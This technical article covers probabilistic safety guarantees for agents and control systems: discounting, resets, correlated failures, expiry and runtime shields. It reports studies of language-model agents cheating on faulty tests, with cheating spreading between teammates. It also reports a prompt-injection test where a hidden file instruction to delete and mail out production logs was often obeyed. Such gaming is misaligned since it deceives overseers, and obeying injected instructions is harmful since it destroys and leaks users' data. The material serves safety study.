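Deleting a faulty rule from an agent's memory may not be enough, because the agent also has records of the tasks it did by following the rule and may derive it again from them. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, found associations between old and newly derived rules that fit this explanation. Their design keeps the records but discards the derived guidance after every task. It had a higher overall success rate than the designs that stored the guidance, although mistakes can still return through the records.

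*The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) reports more encouraging results from tests of four small language models with outdated memories. Without a better source, the models relied on the outdated value at least 92 percent of the time. When an authoritative tool was available, only the smallest model still relied on it, in 19 percent of cases.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, compared continuing a conversation with starting fresh. The agents worked on programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating. When the conversation continued, 70 percent of agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted cheated on the next problem, compared with 32 percent of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. Discarding the conversation but keeping the notes removed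 most of the effect.

### How risk adds up over runs

Even with perfect resets, a small risk per run accumulates. At 0.1 percent per run, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 independent runs is

1 − 0.999^1000 = 63 percent.

To compare runs of different lengths, let r be the failure probability per run and m the mean number of steps a run actually takes. On average, K runs produce K·r failures in K·m steps, so the long-run failure rate is r/m per step.

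At 50 steps a second and γ = 0.99, runs average two seconds, so a robot that starts a new run after every stop completes about 43,000 runs a day. A guarantee that limits the discounted failure probability to 0.1 percent per run then allows about 43 failures a day.

Now suppose that every step fails with probability p, whatever happened before. The system takes step t before anyone knows how it will turn out, so the probability of failing at that step is p times the probability of taking it. Adding up over all steps gives

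r = Σ p·P(the run takes step t) = p·m,

and therefore r/m = p. The stopping rule has dropped out. It can be a coin, a time limit or an inspector's decision, as long as it doesn't depend on advance knowledge of the next step's outcome. Cutting a deployment into shorter runs lowers the risk per run and raises the number of runs in the same proportion.

The next table gives the expected number of failures in a million steps for three systems that start over after every stop or failure. The first is the earlier machine with a constant failure probability of 0.0001 per step, and the second is the earlier machine whose failure probability rises by one in a million each step. The third can fail only at the first step of a run, with probability 0.001, like a drone that is in danger only during take-off.

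| Maximum steps per run | Constant risk | Rising risk | Risk at the first step only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 100 | 5.5 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 460 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 798 | 0.1 |

Frequent resets help only the system whose danger grows during a run, and they make the third system much worse.

Shaik and Venkataraman compare a robot that is never reset with one that is reset every N steps. The first is certain to get trapped eventually if every step carries at least some fixed risk. They bound the second robot's risk by 1 − (1 − ε)^N, where ε is the highest risk at any step. That bound covers one episode. Over K episodes it becomes 1 − (1 − ε)^(KN), the same as for a single run of KN steps. Resets do prevent failures in their simulated four-legged robot, whose motors wear out with use, because each reset comes before a joint locks. On a real robot, this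 would work only if each reset included repairing the motors as well as returning the robot to its starting position.

Errors in the model accumulate in the same way. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model that is wrong with probability at most ε per step. A policy that is provably safe in the model for n steps is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in a million, this lower bound is about 99.99 percent for one run of 100 steps, but about 90 percent for 1,000 such runs all being safe.

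### Runs and copies that fail together

With a risk of 0.1 percent per run, the expected number of failures in 1,000 runs is 1, whether or not the runs are independent. The chance of at least one failure is 63 percent if the runs are independent, but it can be much lower otherwise. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a model has a flaw that makes each run fail with probability 0.1, and that without the flaw no run fails. The average risk per run is still 0.1 percent, but the chance of any failure in 1,000 runs is only 1 percent. If the flaw exists, there will be about 100 failures.

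An operator of this model faces a failure rate of either zero or 10 percent per run, never the average. If the flaw is always active, testing reveals it quickly, because a flawed model has only about a 1 in 40,000 chance of completing 100 test runs without a failure. If the flaw needs a trigger, such as a network outage, test runs without the trigger will miss it, no matter how many there are.

A shared cause can also stop many systems at once. On March 31, 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, some of them in heavy traffic, according to the police statement cited in *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026). That many independent breakdowns would almost never happen at the same time.

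Copies of one model share all its flaws, and together they encounter rare situations sooner than one copy would. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) gives the probability that at least one of n independently drawn queries has a risk above a chosen limit as 1 − F^n, where F is the share of queries with risk at or below the limit. If one query in 10,000 exceeds the limit, the probability of at least one such query in 10,000 is 63 percent, and a hundred copies reach that total after 100 queries each.

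Copies can also influence each other. In Vaid's experiments, 94 percent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4 percent of those who had seen only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. The effect depends on the model, since Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these tests. For models that do imitate cheating teammates, a failure rate measured on a single agent can greatly underestimate the rate in a team.

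Correlation matters most when a second model is used to catch the first one's failures. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two redundant components fail independently, each with probability at most 1/n, then both fail with probability at most 1/n². For two models that each fail with probability 0.1 percent, that is one in a million. But if the second model fails in exactly the same cases as the first, the probability that both fail is still 0.1 percent.

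Different models don't necessarily fail independently. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), all 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems. That is 5.2 percent, twice the rate predicted by a statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs, although 17 cases leave a wide margin of error. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers pick identical wrong answers more often than chance. An operator who relies on a monitor therefore has to measure how often it misses failures by the particular agent it watches, because multiplying two separately measured failure rates can understate the risk a thousandfold.

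## How can a claim and a deployment be made to match?

A developer can arrange a deployment so that runs end the way the discount factor assumes, or choose a claim that fits the way runs already end. The table compares five ways of doing this.

| Option | What has to be true | What it limits | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop the system by a random draw | The draw is independent of the system, and stopping is harmless | Risk per run | Unfinished work |
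| Fit γ to the real lifetime | Runs end at a roughly constant rate | Risk over a lifetime | A very accurate model |
| Certify N steps, then expire | No run lasts longer than N steps, and stopping is harmless | Risk within N steps | Repeated verification |
| Maximize the long-run average of safe steps | Finitely many states, with known transition probabilities | Risk of ever failing | No help if every policy fails eventually |
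| Give each step a risk budget | A safe backup policy exists, and the risk of each action can be checked | Risk of ever failing | Less freedom as the run goes on |

### Stopping by a random draw

The most literal option is to add a device outside the system that makes a random draw at every step and halts the system with probability 1 − γ. The discounted risk is then the real risk per run.

Supervisors, time limits and crashes may also end runs. A system that fails before the earliest of these stops has also failed before the coin's stop, so as long as stopping is itself harmless, extra stops can only lower the risk. Only the coin has to be independent of danger. In the earlier example where calm runs end early and risky ones go on, adding a coin with γ = 0.99 cuts the real risk from 5 percent to 0.8 percent. The discounted risk, calculated without the other stops, is 0.9 percent and is now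 a valid upper bound on the real risk.

Netflix's program Chaos Monkey uses a coin of this kind to switch off the company's own servers at random, which tests whether the service keeps working without them. Every weekday, the program tosses a weighted coin for each group of servers. If the coin comes up heads, it switches off one server in the group at a random time between 9 a.m. and 3 p.m. The number of weekdays between shutdowns in a group therefore follows a geometric distribution.

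Several details that don't matter for this purpose would invalidate a safety claim. No server stops at the weekend, so the rate is constant per working day but not per hour. In a group of ten, each server has about a tenth of the group's stopping rate. Operators can also set a minimum gap between stops, and Netflix's documentation says that the gaps then no longer follow a geometric distribution. With a daily stopping probability of 1/5 and two days guaranteed to be free of stops, the real risk can be 0.8^(−2) ≈ 1.56 times the discounted risk. ACM Queue describes a version that makes a random draw every hour and lets each service change the probability or opt out.

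Before a safety claim can be applied to a deployment, someone has to verify the stopping rate, the independence of the random draws that decide whether the system stops, and that the system does stop when a draw says it should. There must be one draw per step of the model, because a system that acts twice between draws has half the assumed stopping rate per action. About 400 recorded stops are enough to estimate the rate to within 10 percent, and a rate 10 percent lower than assumed can double the risk.

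Independence has to come from the design, since records can't establish it. Li and colleagues draw the run's full length from a geometric distribution, which is mathematically the same as tossing a coin at each step. In a real system, however, a stopping time drawn in advance is stored in memory, and an agent that finds it can take more risks near the end. If the system instead makes a fresh draw at each step, there is no stored stopping time for the agent to find.

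If the switch does not work in one run in 1,000, the bound on the risk rises by 0.1 percentage points. The bound also rises by almost the full probability that a stop causes harm.

The main drawback of random stopping is lost work. At γ = 0.99, a job of 500 steps has a 0.7 percent chance of finishing before it is stopped, and restarting from the beginning after each stop would take about 15,000 steps on average. For 99 percent of such jobs to finish, γ has to be about 0.99998. The guarantee must then cover an effective horizon of 50,000 steps, a hundred times the length of the job. Resuming each job where it stopped would save the work, but stopping would then no longer prevent late failures.

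### Fitting γ to the lifetime

The second option leaves the deployment alone and changes γ. Reinhardt, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes*, consider a process whose controller acts once an hour and which has a 70 percent chance of lasting 20 years, or 175,200 steps. Solving

γ^175,200 = 0.7

gives γ ≈ 0.99999796, about two millionths below 1. They conclude that long-lived engineering systems call for discount factors extremely close to 1. (Their own example, a small energy store, uses γ = 0.99. With hourly steps, that would mean an average life of about four days.)

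They also call geometric discounting a coarse model of a finite lifetime. With this γ, the average lifetime is 56 years, and 17 percent of processes last more than a century. Real equipment wears out sooner, but the poor fit makes little difference here. If every process runs for exactly 20 years, the conversion for fixed-length runs multiplies the discounted risk by only 1/0.7, or about 1.43.

The greater difficulty is the accuracy of the model. In the error bound from the simulation lemma, the factor γ/(1 − γ) rises from 99 at γ = 0.99 to about 491,000 here. Misplacing one part in 100,000 of each row's transition probabilities changes the discounted risk by at most 0.001 at γ = 0.99. For the same error here, the simple bound is 4.9, which is useless because the risk cannot exceed 1, and Lobel and Parr's sharper bound is 0.83.

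Lobel and Parr observe that in the worst case a transition error acts like a change in the discount factor. The misplaced probability adds a chance, at every step, that the system enters a state it never leaves. If that state is a failure, the error in the estimated risk is the probability that this happens before the run stops. When the misplaced probability equals the per-step stopping probability, 1 − γ, the two events are about equally likely to come first, so the error bound is about one half. A useful risk estimate therefore needs a transition error much smaller than 1 − γ.

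Determining the discounted risk to within 0.001 requires a transition matrix with at most two parts in a billion of each row's probability in the wrong place. Establishing this for a single state with 95 percent confidence would take about 1.5 billion hourly observations, or 170,000 years, even if no unexpected transition occurred. Switching to a claim about exactly 175,200 steps hardly helps, since it still requires an accuracy of about six parts in a billion.

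If the stopping rate isn't constant, developers don't have to fit a single γ. Schultheis and colleagues let the termination rate vary over time and use the resulting survival function as the discount. *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons* (2025) extends policy-gradient methods, which gradually adjust a policy to increase expected reward, to runs of random length, with geometric stopping as a special case. Training runs can then end the way real ones do. But if the stopping rate depends on how long the run has lasted, the best action generally does too, so the agent has to keep track of time.

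### Expiry and re-verification

A fixed expiry requires less knowledge of how runs end. If no run lasts longer than N steps, a bound on the risk within N steps covers every run. The times of earlier stops can follow any distribution and can depend on danger, provided the stops themselves are harmless.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose that the operator deploy the system for a finite time. If nobody has successfully verified it for redeployment by the end of that time, it shuts down or switches to a safe mode. A shorter period also makes verification easier, because the proof has to cover fewer steps. They suggest that hardware could enforce such limits, and they list provably time-limited, or "mortal", AI hardware among the simpler goals for formal proof.

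Each renewal has to start from the system's present condition, and the risks of successive periods add up.

Certificates under the EU's AI Act also expire. According to the European Commission's *Article 44* page, they last at most five years for AI in products covered by certain EU product laws and four years for listed high-risk uses, and extending one requires a new assessment. These limits were not designed as horizons for a proof. A robot that acts 50 times a second takes about eight billion steps in five years.

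The available proofs can give loose bounds even over short periods. Laurenti and Lahijanian test their barrier-function bound, which grows in proportion to N, on a point that moves at random along a line. A carefully chosen barrier function certifies at least an 83 percent chance of staying safe for ten steps, although the true chance is above 98 percent. The simplest barrier function, equal to 1 in the unsafe set and 0 elsewhere, provides no guarantee.

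### A certificate for tool-using agents

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) applies a fixed horizon to agents built on language models. These agents act through tool calls, such as reading a file or sending a message. A filter, or shield, sits between the agent and its tools and allows only certain calls in each situation. The certificate puts an upper bound on the probability of an irreversible harm within T executed calls.

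The state is a short list of yes-or-no facts chosen by an engineer, such as whether the agent can write to files and whether it is in a protected directory. The method makes four assumptions:

- Given these facts and the next call, the rest of the conversation provides no further information about what happens next.
- Harm is permanent.
- A "halt" action, which hands control to a person, is always available and safe.
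- The environment responds to a call in the same way whichever model makes it.

The engineer must also list every possible next state for each call, but doesn't need to know the probabilities. These come from ordinary logs. For each combination of state and call, the method uses a number of observations n fixed before anyone looks at the data. If the logs contain fewer, it allows any probabilities at all over the listed next states. Otherwise it allows all those within an L1 distance β of the observed frequencies, where

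β = √((2/n)·ln((2^m − 2)·R/c)).

Here m is the number of possible next states, R is the number of combinations, and c is the accepted chance that the logs are unrepresentative. With n = 4,000, m = 2, R = 100 and c = 0.05, β is 0.064, so the worse outcome may have a probability of up to 3.2 percent.

The calculation then takes the worst case at every step. Let V_0 be 1 in the unsafe states and 0 elsewhere. For every other state except the halted one, which keeps the value 0,

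V_k(s) = max Σ q(s′)·V_(k−1)(s′),

where the maximum covers every permitted call and every distribution q that the logs allow for it. In unsafe states V_k stays at 1. After T rounds, V_T at the start is an upper bound on the risk. With probability at least 1 − c, it holds for every possible agent behind the shield, including one that tries to cause harm. An operator can therefore replace the language model without repeating the calculation.

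Each round adds at most β to the gap between this bound and the true worst-case risk, so over T rounds the gap is at most T·β. Since β shrinks like 1/√M with the number of logged episodes M, the gap is at most proportional to T/√M, provided the logs cover all the relevant calls. If the horizon T doubles, keeping the same guaranteed gap requires four times as many logged episodes.

Baheri and Wei first tested the method on a small grid where they could calculate the true risk. With 12,000 logged episodes and T = 16, the shield had a certified risk of 7.2 percent and a true worst-case risk of 0.9 percent. They repeated the test 100 times at each of two log sizes, with new logs and a new shield each time, and the true risk was always below the certified risk.

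They then built a shield for a simulated file system from 4,000 episodes by a scripted agent that never did anything dangerous. A simpler method treated the observed frequencies as exact, so it gave the unseen hazards zero probability and certified zero risk. Under that method, an adversarial agent caused harm every time. Their shield prevented this harm while forbidding only 4.2 percent of the combinations of state and call.

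Finally, seven controllers used this shield for 150 episodes each. One was the scripted agent, and the other six were three small Qwen2.5 language models at two settings each. In 39 of the 150 episodes, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and mail them out. Without the shield, the controllers caused harm in 0 to 84.7 percent of episodes, depending on the controller. With it, none caused harm in any of the 1,050 episodes, which puts their average risk below 0.29 percent with 95 percent confidence. The largest model obeyed the hidden instruction in 31 of 39 attacks without the shield. The shield blocked every such deletion, and the model completed as many tasks as before.

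These episodes lasted at most ten executed calls in an environment the researchers built. The certificate also covers more capable models, but only if the listed facts capture everything relevant. A statistical test on the logs can reveal some omissions. When Baheri and Wei removed from the list the fact that the agent had received confirmation, the test flagged four of the seven combinations it could check. They stress that passing the test doesn't prove the list is complete. A stronger model might also find a route to harm that no logged agent took and the engineer didn't consider.

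### Doing without a discount factor

If a system has no natural end, the claim can cover its whole future. *Probabilistic Safety Guarantee for Stochastic Control Systems Using Average Reward MDPs* (Omidi, Petrik and colleagues, 2025) assigns a reward of 1 to every safe step and makes every unsafe state permanent. A run that never fails has a long-run average reward of 1, while a run that fails, however late, has an average of 0 because its finite total is spread over infinitely many steps. The expected average is therefore the probability of never failing.

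For the tank with the worn valve, replacing it scores 0.995 and leaving it alone scores 0, so the agent no longer gains by postponing an inevitable failure. Omidi and colleagues find the best policy with a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem. On two simulated control tasks, the safe set from an earlier discounted method changed with the discount rate, while the set from their method matched the undiscounted answer.

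The method needs finitely many states and actions and known transition probabilities. In the experiments, the researchers estimated each row of transition probabilities from 100 simulations. A transition with probability 0.001 has a 90 percent chance of never appearing in that many, and one missing transition can change an undiscounted risk from 1 to 0. They also clipped the random disturbances to a fixed range. With unbounded noise, these systems would be certain to fail eventually, so every policy would score 0.

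The average can't rank such policies. Reinhardt and colleagues object that average-cost criteria ignore a system's early behavior. For safety, this means a machine that lasts a day and one that lasts a century both score 0.

Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, also avoid discounting failures, but divide the permitted risk among the steps. A learned policy proposes an action at each step t. The system takes it only if taking it and then following a backup policy forever carries a risk below ε_t. Otherwise the backup policy acts. The budgets ε_t add up to at most ε, for example

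ε_t = 6ε/(π²·(t + 1)²).

We can bound the total risk by assigning each failure to the last step at which the learned policy acted. After that step only the backup policy acted, so the failures assigned to step t have a total probability of at most ε_t. If the learned policy never acted, the failure counts toward the risk of running the backup policy from the start. The total is therefore at most that risk plus ε.

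The paper's theorem bounds the total risk at ε, provided the backup policy's risk from the start is also below ε. This bound is slightly too strong. Let ε be 1 percent, and suppose the first step fails with probability 0.9 percent whatever the agent does. If the backup policy is perfectly safe afterwards, the learned policy can still use almost all of the later budgets, which adds 0.39 percent and brings the total to 1.29 percent. A claim of 1 percent is correct if the backup policy's risk and the budgets add up to 1 percent.

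The budgets must shrink towards zero for their sum to be finite. With the series above and ε = 1 percent, the budget is 0.6 percent at the first step and about six in ten million at step 100. The learned policy can then act only where the backup policy is almost perfectly safe. Budgets of (1 − γ)γ^t·ε also add up to ε. With these, γ would control how fast the allowance runs out, but a late failure would still count in full.

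If the transition probabilities are unknown, the guarantee needs two more conditions. First, if an action's risk exceeds its budget, the risk within some finite number of steps H must already exceed it. For example, a car too close to an obstacle is bound to hit it soon. Second, the agent must try every action in every state often enough, and the required number of trials grows with (H/ε_t)². For H = 100 and the budget at step 100, that factor alone is about 3 × 10^16. The factor grows without limit as the budgets shrink, so no finite amount of data can verify every step of an endless run.

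Goodall and Belardinelli also tested the version with known probabilities against ProbShield, an earlier method with a similar guarantee. Their method earned more reward on all four tasks. Its measured safety was above the required level on three tasks, but on the fourth it was 95.1 percent, below the required 96 percent. They note that, for finite episodes of length T, an equal budget of ε/T per step is simple but usually too cautious.

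### A model statement

A discounted guarantee can be useful without any of these changes if it comes with enough information to convert it. The table gives a complete statement for an invented deployment of self-driving carts in a warehouse.

| Item | Statement |
| --- | --- |
| Failure | A collision that injures someone |
| Start of a run | At the charging dock, after an inspection, with the memory cleared |
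| Step | 1 second |
| Discount factor | γ = 1 − 1/36,000, or about 0.99997 |
| Effective horizon | 36,000 steps, or 10 hours |
| Discounted risk | At most 0.01 percent, proved in a model of the cart and the warehouse |
| How runs end | A separate timer cuts the motor after 8 hours, and no run in last year's records lasted longer. Staff may stop a cart sooner. |
| After a stop | The cart stands in the aisle with its brakes on. No one was injured in 60,000 test stops, so the risk per stop is below 0.005 percent with 95 percent confidence. |
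| Number of runs | 1,000 a year: four carts, 250 shifts each |

The timer allows at most 28,800 steps, so the conversion for fixed-length runs multiplies the discounted risk by γ^(−28,800) ≈ 2.23. That gives 0.022 percent, and the stop adds at most 0.005 percent, for a total of at most 0.027 percent per run. Over 1,000 runs, the expected number of failures is at most 0.27. The chance of at least one injury in a year is therefore at most 27 percent, whether or not the runs are independent.

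A random stop would remove the need for the conversion. Suppose a device also halts each cart with probability 1/36,000 every second, and after each halt staff inspect the cart and start a new run, until the shift ends. Each run then has a risk of at most 0.015 percent, including the stop. But the device interrupts an eight-hour shift 0.8 times on average, so there are 1,800 runs a year instead of 1,000, and the bound for the year is again 27 percent.
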